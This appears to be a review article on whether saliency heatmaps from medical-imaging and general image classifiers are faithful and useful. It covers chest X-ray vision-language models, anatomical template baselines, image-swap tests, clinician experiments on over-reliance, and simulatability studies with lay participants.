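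The classifiers' success is little evidence that their heatmaps are faithful. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report how well the classifiers' heatmaps correlate with a causal map, which was the most informative test for the other models. They did run an insertion test, in which the DenseNet scored 0.690 with its heatmap's order and 0.666 with a random order. That difference of 0.024 is statistically solid but tiny, and the vision-language models also differed from random order by at most 0.024. The controls do serve their intended purpose, which was to show that the localisation measures can detect a better-than-chance match.

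The patch test also has limits. A small nodule may occupy only part of a patch, and the researchers had to use a coarser 8-by-8 grid for Qwen3-VL because of memory constraints. Filling patches with grey can create unnatural images, as in other removal tests, but no other filling they tried produced a positive correlation.

Hiding one patch at a time can also miss evidence that appears more than once, such as fluid on both sides of the chest. The causal map then contains mostly noise, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. This could explain why the correlations are so weak, but not why those for MedGemma and Qwen3-VL were negative on PadChest. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that heatmaps often miss a region even after edits have shown that it caused the answer.

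### Heatmaps against average anatomy

Most chest diseases usually appear in the same area, so a heatmap can match radiologists' markings fairly well without using the patient's X-ray. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used this to set a stricter standard for heatmaps.

According to The New Indian Express, a team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy audited four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The team compared the models' heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with those regions, followed by MedGemma's and then those of the two LLaVA models.

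The audit also included simple templates made from average anatomical positions. A template for fluid around the lungs, for instance, would mark where this fluid usually collects and would be the same for every patient. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report on the audit, the models' attention was no more accurate than these templates on typical cases. On atypical cases, where the disease lay far from its average position, only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma produced maps that clearly depended on the individual X-ray.

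Suppose 90 of 100 patients have a disease in its usual place. A template that always marks that place scores 90% without using any image. A model whose map finds the disease in the same 90 patients and in five of the other 10 scores 95%, but only those five cases are evidence that its map followed the image. Readers who saw only the 95% would probably count far more of the cases as evidence.

The same comparison would make other localisation scores easier to interpret, including Harrison.Rad's 90.2% and the DenseNet's 96.4% for enlarged hearts. Beating the template shows only that a map depends on the image, and the map could still mark a lesion that the model didn't use for its answer.

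The Hyderabad researchers also found that localisation got worse when they withheld the diagnosis from the models. Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, suggested that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap doesn't explain how the model reached the diagnosis.

Two radiologists then judged heatmaps in a study of 124 cases and rated MedGemma's above MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2 had the better overlap. According to the researchers, radiologists often examine the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends, so they may find a broader map more useful than one that fits tightly around the lesion.

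Two readers are too few to establish what radiologists in general prefer, but their ratings show that overlap is a poor substitute for an expert's opinion. Expert opinion is also a poor measure of faithfulness. The readers preferred the maps from MedGemma-4B, whose attention was nearly unrelated to causal effect in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test. The two studies may have computed their maps differently, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but neither overlap nor expert approval would have revealed how weakly the model's attention was related to causal effect.

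### Correct answers without the X-ray

A heatmap always highlights something, even when the model would have given the same answer without the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models' answers stay the same without it. The study put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems, two of which received only the text.

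One of the text-only systems, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% correctly. Two systems that received the X-rays, LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, scored lower, at 47.9% and 46.6%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. On a subset in which every finding was present, the text-only system reached 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". A high score on such a subset therefore doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray.

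The more revealing test kept the question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. In one version, the new patient had the same status for the finding in question, so a correct answer should have stayed the same. In the other, the new patient had the opposite status, so it should have changed. The researchers counted how many of each system's originally correct answers changed:

| System | Changed after a same-status swap | Changed after an opposite-status swap |
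|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

A perfect system would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The first three systems clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their answers when the swap made them wrong. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often under both swaps, so its changes didn't depend on the disease.

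LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so no region of the X-ray affected its answers, and a faithful heatmap would be blank. Software can still draw an attention map for the model, and that map may cover the diseased area.

The researchers also replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer, responding that the image did not show a chest. Mistral-Small-4-119B gave the same answer in 87.1% of the cases it had answered correctly with the X-ray.

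These checks need neither a heatmap nor access to the model's weights, so a hospital could run them before asking which part of an X-ray a model uses. They would also be worth repeating for each new version. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* announces a successor to the MedGemma models in these studies, but also mentions that developers had already built over 1,000 specialised models from the earlier ones.

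In CheXlocalize, heatmaps tended to overlap better with the radiologists' outlines when the model was more confident, though the rank correlation was only 0.285 across all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use when a classifier is confident that a disease is present. Lotfinia and colleagues tested vision-language models by blacking out the region a radiologist had marked, which changed some correct answers but not others. The models had been no more confident in the answers that depended on the region, so their confidence didn't help identify those answers.

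## Doctors with different expertise using the same explanations

Experiments with doctors can show how they use a heatmap, whereas comparing the heatmap with a radiologist's outline or a causal map can't. Such experiments can also test whether the same explanation serves both experts and non-experts, by comparing how much each group gains from it. Two large experiments with chest X-rays made this comparison, though neither used a computed heatmap.

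### Arrows on the X-ray

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis. A senior radiologist on the team had prepared all of this advice, and it was all correct, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area that led to the diagnosis. The analysis left out two cases, one because the X-ray was normal and one because of a technical fault.

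The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arrows had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and by that standard only the non-radiologists' gain was significant.

But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ. For that, we need the interaction:

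gain for non-radiologists − gain for radiologists = 5.66 − 3.41 = 2.25 points

The regression Gaube and colleagues report has no term for this difference. The two p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is roughly √(2.8² + 2.2²) = 3.6 points. A difference of 2.25 points could easily arise by chance. Detecting a difference that size reliably would take about twenty times as much data.

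The radiologists also had less room to improve. Suppose the non-radiologists started at 80% accuracy and the radiologists at 90%. The odds of a correct diagnosis would rise by a factor of 1.49 for the non-radiologists and 1.57 for the radiologists. By that measure, the arrows would have helped both groups about equally. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists substantially too.

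Another problem is how the experiment measured accuracy. Participants agreed or disagreed with the suggested diagnosis, and since it was always right, every agreement counted as correct. Arrows that only made the advice more persuasive would have produced the same gain as arrows that helped people see the disease. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

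### Boxes, prototypes and wrong advice

A later experiment reused the eight cases and gave wrong advice for two of them. Its participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians in the United States, three quarters of them still in residency. Everyone looked at each X-ray first and then saw the advice, which came from a simulated AI system. Some participants always got a local explanation, a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others got a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's. Radiologists had prepared both kinds by hand.

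When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with prototypes. In the statistical model, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high with boxes as with prototypes. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with prototypes, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, but we don't know how many because nobody recorded a diagnosis before the advice appeared. Still, on the same eight cases, physicians were right 89% of the time with correct advice and 25% of the time with wrong advice, so they relied on it heavily.

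Boxes also made physicians quicker to adopt the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on the AI without verifying its diagnosis.

This experiment did test for an interaction with expertise, and found one that also involved the AI's stated confidence. The table shows how much higher the odds of a correct diagnosis were with boxes than with prototypes when the advice was correct:

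| Readers | AI confidence 65–79% | AI confidence 80–94% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 1.1 times (not significant) | 5.1 times |
| Radiologists | 3.1 times | 1.8 times (not significant) |

The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, while radiologists were sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence. The pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests) but hard to interpret, because the researchers also drew tighter boxes when the stated confidence was high. Non-radiologists may have responded to the stated confidence, the tighter box or both. If we average the two columns on the model's logarithmic scale, boxes are about 2.3 times better than prototypes for both groups. Expertise therefore seems to have affected when boxes helped, but not their overall advantage over prototypes.

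Radiologists and non-radiologists differed more clearly when they rated how useful the advice was, on a scale from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, while non-radiologists rated it only 0.39 points higher. The radiologists were better at noticing bad advice, but both groups were rating the advice as a whole, not the boxes.

### What hand-drawn marks can show about heatmaps

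Radiologists made the arrows and boxes in both experiments, but some or all participants were told that an AI system had made them. Neither experiment used a working classifier, so the marks couldn't be faithful or unfaithful to one. Any gain from them is best treated as an optimistic estimate of how much a heatmap could help by highlighting the right place, since the comparisons with radiologists' outlines showed that computed heatmaps often highlight other places.

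The warning about over-reliance applies more easily to computed heatmaps. A mark beside a wrong diagnosis can make the diagnosis more convincing, whether a radiologist drew the mark or software computed it.

### Heatmaps from a real classifier

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested real heatmaps on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were mostly not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a short text written by the model, or with both. The researchers picked cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is different from how faithful it was.

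Accuracy over all cases didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, but this average combined opposite effects. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with both. The text made them more likely to agree with the AI, which is a good policy when the AI is usually right. The AI's advice was wrong in 30% of cases, so a loss of 6.2 points on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 1.9 points, and a gain of 2.7 points on the other 70% would cancel it. If the AI were less accurate, the same text would reduce overall accuracy.

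Heatmaps helped or hurt depending on whether their quality matched that of the AI's advice. In one case the AI correctly reported aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs), but its explanations were poor, and participants did worse than with no explanation. In another, it wrongly reported bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. Across all such mismatches, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. When advice and explanation were both good or both bad, a heatmap combined with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

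This means that making heatmaps more plausible may not make them safer. A medically sensible heatmap is helpful when the diagnosis is correct, but it removes a clue that the diagnosis is wrong when it is.

The participants resembled the non-radiologists who had gained 5.66 points from arrows, but heatmaps gave them no significant gain on average. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in several ways, including the accuracy of the advice. Still, it suggests that the result with arrows, which were always right, is too narrow to support the conclusion that non-radiologists benefit from visual explanations in general.

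### Students and qualified radiographers

Most studies show people the heatmap together with the AI's answer, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed them one after the other in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Their participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant decided whether anything was wrong in three examinations of arms or hands. They then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and answered again, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used a weak AI, which was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

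The percentages of correct answers were:

| Examinations and readers | Before AI | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, students | 49.9 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| All, qualified | 57.4 | 57.5 | 64.9 |
| Abnormality present, students | 63.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
| Abnormality present, qualified | 68.4 | 64.5 | 84.8 |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| AI wrong, qualified | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

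Across both groups combined, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. This may be because a heatmap without a diagnosis marks an area but doesn't show whether the AI classified it as broken or healthy. Someone who had correctly spotted a fracture might then change their mind because the colours were elsewhere.

The students lost 12.6 points at this step and the qualified radiographers lost 3.9, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the two audiences. Only nine examinations contained an abnormality, and on average about seven students and five qualified radiographers completed each examination. Rainey and colleagues don't report a test of whether the heatmap's effect differed between the groups. Many participants also used their phones, which are a poor substitute for a clinical display.

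There is better evidence that students were more easily influenced. They reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for the qualified radiographers, a significant difference. Following the AI's diagnosis more often could be reasonable, since the AI was right 57.1% of the time, which was better than the students' unaided accuracy and about the same as the qualified group's. But students also followed it when it was wrong, and their accuracy on those examinations fell by 9.6 points.

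### What doctors like and what helps them

Asking doctors which explanation they like is much cheaper than running an experiment, but their preferences are a poor guide to performance. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants liked text best, although it led to the most over-reliance. They liked heatmaps least, slightly less than no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, when both were equally accurate.

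Heatmaps did just as badly in a survey of 33 physicians and medical students by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were:

| Quality rated | Heatmap | No explanation | Box | Box with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 2.73 | 3.24 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 2.03 | 1.85 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
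| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.06 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Usable in practice | 2.42 | 2.64 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

Wagner and Schlippe conclude that heatmaps slow diagnosis, but they surveyed physicians for their opinions and didn't time them. Kayser and colleagues timed their participants, who took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 42.8 with text. The surveyed physicians were therefore right that heatmaps add time, though not much. They were probably wrong about written reports, which they rated as faster than no explanation.

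Wagner and Schlippe also gave participants one correct and one false AI diagnosis for each type of explanation. Half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, but with only two cases per type, this result may reflect which X-rays were shown with heatmaps. Even with the popular combination of box and report, 32% of the answers were false and another 20% were partly false.

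High ratings from doctors don't show that a heatmap is faithful either, as the chest X-ray studies already suggested. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues asked 21 ophthalmologists how well heatmaps of retinal scans agreed with the classifier's diagnosis. The ophthalmologists gave the highest ratings to a new method that marks the patches most unlike the scan as a whole. Its heatmaps, like attention maps, are not specific to the predicted class. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings measure clinical plausibility.

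The wider literature shows a similar gap between opinion and performance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found that heatmaps and other attribution methods improved clinicians' perceptions more clearly than their decisions. Two of the stronger studies show this well:

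- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps accompanied it. The last step was not significant.
- Forty-five emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts. The model was accurate, but they didn't change their diagnoses.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit. Both used explanations designed to make people reconsider their judgments. The median study had ten clinicians, so many of the positive results in this literature are weak.

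Explaining an AI's predictions can make doctors more accurate, but the gain is small and doesn't always appear. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations didn't raise it significantly further. A 2025 follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%. However, only 34 of the dermatologists improved with explanations, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

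### When a heatmap answers the wrong question

Some of doctors' dislike of heatmaps comes from what they need to know at that moment. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery, where a slip can injure a major artery. Of five additions to the outlines, the surgeons preferred a map of how certain the AI was at each point and a certainty score for each structure. They gave the heatmap the lowest satisfaction rating and didn't rank it significantly above the plain outlines.

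One surgeon objected that the heatmap emphasised obvious structures and neglected the transitional areas between them, which are the most dangerous. Another pointed out that it showed which areas the AI was using but not whether it was confident. The researchers had drawn all the displays by hand over a single image, so the first complaint is about an illustration, not a computed map. The second would apply to any attribution heatmap, however faithful, because a region can contribute strongly to an uncertain prediction.

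Radiologists were more positive in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026), which reports interviews with 11 of them in Thailand and with 10 AI experts. All 11 used AI for chest X-rays every day. They considered heatmaps and confidence levels the most essential information, but many wanted to control when these appeared. Several said they read the X-ray first, form a preliminary diagnosis, check the AI's output and then return to the image. They wanted to switch the overlay on and off, and to see which finding each coloured area belonged to.

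Reading the image first is sensible, but it may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The physicians in the experiment with boxes and prototypes also saw each X-ray before the advice, and they still did very badly when the advice was wrong. The radiologists in Thailand had used such systems for four years and had learned which findings the systems tended to get wrong. Participants in the experiments had no time to learn this.

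### Different readers or different tasks

We can't tell from the two studies whether profession or task explains why the surgeons wanted certainty and the radiologists wanted heatmaps, because the groups differed in both. The surgeons were judging outlines of anatomy during an operation, while the radiologists were looking for disease on a still image. An AI expert interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong attributed the difference to the task. For COVID, readers need to see the pattern across the whole lung, while for other diseases they need a precise boundary.

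The experiment with boxes and prototypes offers a better comparison because the same pool of physicians diagnosed different diseases. When the advice was correct, accuracy for a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) was 80% with prototypes and 97% with boxes. For a collapsed right lung, it was 97% with either. The benefit of boxes over prototypes therefore differed by 17 points between the two diseases, while the benefit of arrows differed by only 2.25 points between radiologists and non-radiologists. Some of the 17-point difference arose because the collapsed lung was the easier case and left little room for improvement.

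People in the same profession can also disagree about the same heatmaps. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, five highly experienced gastroenterologists judged Grad-CAM and concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that produces heatmaps for individual concepts. Three were positive about Grad-CAM, one had mixed feelings and one was negative. Two were positive about the LRP-based maps and three were negative. Several thought the extra information would be a barrier in the clinic, but another valued it, and one preferred no explanations.

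The best-supported difference between audiences is that less experienced readers are more easily influenced and worse at recognising bad advice. The students' changes of mind and the usefulness ratings both support this, and the radiologists in Thailand reported the same about new graduates. This is a reason to protect beginners more from wrong advice, but it doesn't show that they need a different kind of heatmap. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same computed heatmaps for the same cases, include wrong predictions and a condition without heatmaps, and test directly whether the heatmaps' effect depends on experience.

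## Untrained people predicting a classifier from heatmaps

A doctor's diagnosis depends on medical knowledge as well as the heatmap, so it indirectly measures how well the doctor understands the classifier. A more direct test is to ask people to predict what the classifier will do.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is the degree to which people can correctly predict a model's output using its explanations. By this standard, someone understands a dog classifier to the extent that they can predict which photographs it will label "dog", including the ones it gets wrong.

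*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an image. In counterfactual simulation, they see an image with its output and explanation, and predict the output for an altered version. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns something close to counterfactual simulation, because it limits what people can learn from attributions about the effects of small changes to the input. Most experiments with heatmaps use forward simulation.

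A forward test can overstate how well people understand a classifier if they see the explanation while predicting. If a method put a red dot in the corner of every image classified as a wolf, people would get a perfect score without learning anything about the classifier. Some experiments therefore show people heatmaps during training but not during the test.

Experiments with people are hard to run at scale, so some researchers use language models instead of people. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, these simulators can bypass the explanations. When they do, their accuracy shows little about what a person would learn from the explanations.

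### Cats and horses explained with LRP

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a forward test of LRP with 64 people who had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning. Each person predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat in each of seven new photographs and a horse in each of seven others.

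Each photograph came with 12 similar training images and the network's results for those images: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. Independently of that, half saw the network's class scores. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge.

Participants with LRP maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the classifier's results, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The class scores had no significant effect, and neither the maps nor the scores made people more confident.

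Even 60.7% is below the 71% that participants would have scored by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants did worse because they expected the network to be right more often than it was. They forecast a correct result in 67.3% of cases, but the network was correct in 42.9%. They predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses.

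The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants were asked what the network was sensitive to. Things that a heatmap can highlight, such as a horse's legs, tail or outline, made up 83.9% of the answers from participants with maps and 54.6% from those without, who mentioned the background and colours more often.

To predict the result for a new photograph, a participant would need to know how far the score falls when the legs are hidden and whether other features can make up for them, as well as that the legs matter. The maps for animals the classifier missed were almost useless because a heatmap can't mark evidence that is absent. Contrast and lighting can also affect the result, but a heatmap can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole image.

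The choice of LRP rule may partly explain the poor result. Alqaraawi and colleagues give the settings of their alpha-beta rule as α = 2 and β = 1. They presumably subtract the β term, which would make this the same rule as α = 2 and β = −1 when the term is added. Maps from that rule barely depend on VGG-16's upper layers. Participants may therefore have learned which parts of a horse the lower layers respond to, which is little help in predicting whether the upper layers will lead the network to classify an image as a horse. The experiment therefore can't show how useful a better LRP map would be.

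### Wolves, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. It used three tasks, with about 240 people in each after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

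Each participant was in one of eight conditions. In six, the training images came with heatmaps, made by a different method in each condition. A baseline group saw no heatmaps. A control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier that marked eye-catching regions, to check whether any coloured picture would make people pay more attention.

In the wolf task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half the examples, so people who judged by the animal would predict badly. In the leaf task, the classifier distinguished two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by leaf shape, and participants had to discover cues such as the veins or the leaf's edge. In the fox task, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would.

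The researchers divided the accuracy of people trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of the baseline group. After the last round of the wolf task, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers and the baseline group 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34. The table shows this ratio over all three rounds, with significant gains in bold:

| Map shown in training | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
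|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps clearly helped people discover that the classifier relied on the background. They helped less with the leaves, where the baseline group already correctly predicted 78.6% of the classifier's answers by the last round. No method helped with the foxes.

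The best method also changed with the task. Grad-CAM came first for wolves, perhaps because a coarse blob is enough to highlight snow, while gradient saliency did well only for leaves. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant gain for both wolves and leaves. Colin and colleagues didn't test LRP by name, but they did test gradient times input, which gives the same map as LRP's basic rule on ReLU networks, and found no significant gain on any task.

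### Where, but not what

Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps didn't help people with the fox task because a heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier uses but not which feature of that part matters. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the classifier might be responding to their length, their shape or the colour of their fur. This problem doesn't arise in the wolf task, where anyone who sees the snow highlighted can tell that the classifier is responding to snow.

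They checked this idea with a program that estimates how similar two image regions look to people. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the heatmaps were, and on the fox task the regions looked very similar with every method. This supports the explanation without proving it, because the three tasks also differ in other ways.

They also considered whether the useless maps failed because they were too complicated or because they weren't faithful enough. They estimated complexity from how well each map could be compressed. Simpler maps were more useful on the wolf task, but complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes.

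### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

To test that explanation, Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. By this measure of faithfulness, the fox maps were not unusually poor. On the other two tasks, the methods that helped people least were among those with the best deletion scores. The researchers found this alarming because such scores guide the development of new methods.

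The comparison is a good reason to distrust deletion scores as a guide to usefulness, but weaker evidence that people don't benefit from faithful maps. It covers only six methods, which also differ in sharpness and complexity. Deletion scores also depend on the baseline and can contradict insertion scores.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided these problems by varying only how correct the explanation was. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would label a curve A or B. Each curve contained a peak for A or a valley for B, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the decisive stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it sideways so that it only partly covered the right place. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without:

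| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People did clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Nobody who used those two got more than 75% of their predictions right, and guessing would give 50%. The comparison between 100% and 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%.

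A heatmap's correctness matters when people have nothing else to rely on, but a small improvement in a faithfulness score may not help anyone. Correctness probably matters less for photographs, because people can often guess the classifier's answer from the image alone. Even among participants given perfect heatmaps, some predicted very well while others stayed near chance.

The experiment also shows a limit of simulatability as a measure. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

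### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A person using a classifier usually sees its answer and has to decide whether to believe it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this decision in 19 online studies with 50 participants each.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph and a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted species. They thought the classifier was right for 72.4% of its correct predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones. With everyday ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The maps were therefore little help in spotting errors. Kim and colleagues interpret participants' belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias caused by explanations, but they had no group without heatmaps, so participants may have tended to trust the classifier even without them.

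In the main task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, which is when users most need help, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The heatmaps of BagNet, another classifier in the study, are an even clearer example of faithful maps that people can't use. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and picks the class with the highest total, and its heatmaps show exactly this evidence. Participants could find its prediction just by choosing the map with the most red and the least blue. On birds, they did so in 50.4% of cases when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes looked too similar for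 people to compare the totals by eye.

Even so, participants valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

The study also covered two classifiers that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical patches from the training data. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test hid the strength of each match and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how such classifiers work. This objection doesn't affect the Grad-CAM and BagNet results.

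### Recognising the object from a few pixels

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result for LRP, but on a different task. Participants watched the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest gradually appear on a black image, and had one minute to name the object. This is like an insertion test with a person in place of the classifier.

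The experiment used 102 photographs from 17 classes, and 76 people registered and completed 3,836 rounds. The researchers compared a composite version of LRP, occlusion and a prototype-based classifier with maps that other people had made by marking the most informative parts of each image:

| Source of the ranking | Objects recognised | Average number of pixels shown |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
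| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| Prototypes | 88% | 4,662 |
| People | 81% | 3,007 |

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the three methods helped people about equally. That's roughly true of LRP and prototypes, especially since the prototype maps revealed more of the image. Occlusion helped somewhat less, although in successful rounds it needed about as few pixels as LRP.

The results show that these maps tend to highlight recognisable parts of the object, but not that people understood the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by the source tag in the corner of the photo. A faithful map would reveal the tag first, so people couldn't name the horse and the map would score poorly. The researchers acknowledge that showing only the top 10–15% of pixels may hide such shortcuts. Their result therefore doesn't show that LRP helps people predict a classifier, and it is compatible with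 the small gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues found. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses a similar task, in which 43 people named objects from a heatmap and a partly hidden image.

The researchers also hoped to recommend the best method for each person. They found no groups of users who responded differently, though they had few participants. The best method depended more on the image than on the person. Of the three methods, occlusion needed the fewest pixels for 50 of the images, LRP for 35 and prototypes for 17.

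### When heatmaps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that compared people with and without explanations, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies reported several outcomes. They give weak and strong studies equal weight, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

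Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images, whether easy or difficult. They helped more in tasks about the AI, most consistently when people had to detect a bias. In these tasks, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI's prediction was wrong. When people had to judge the image itself, heatmaps helped only if the AI was right, which fits the results with doctors.

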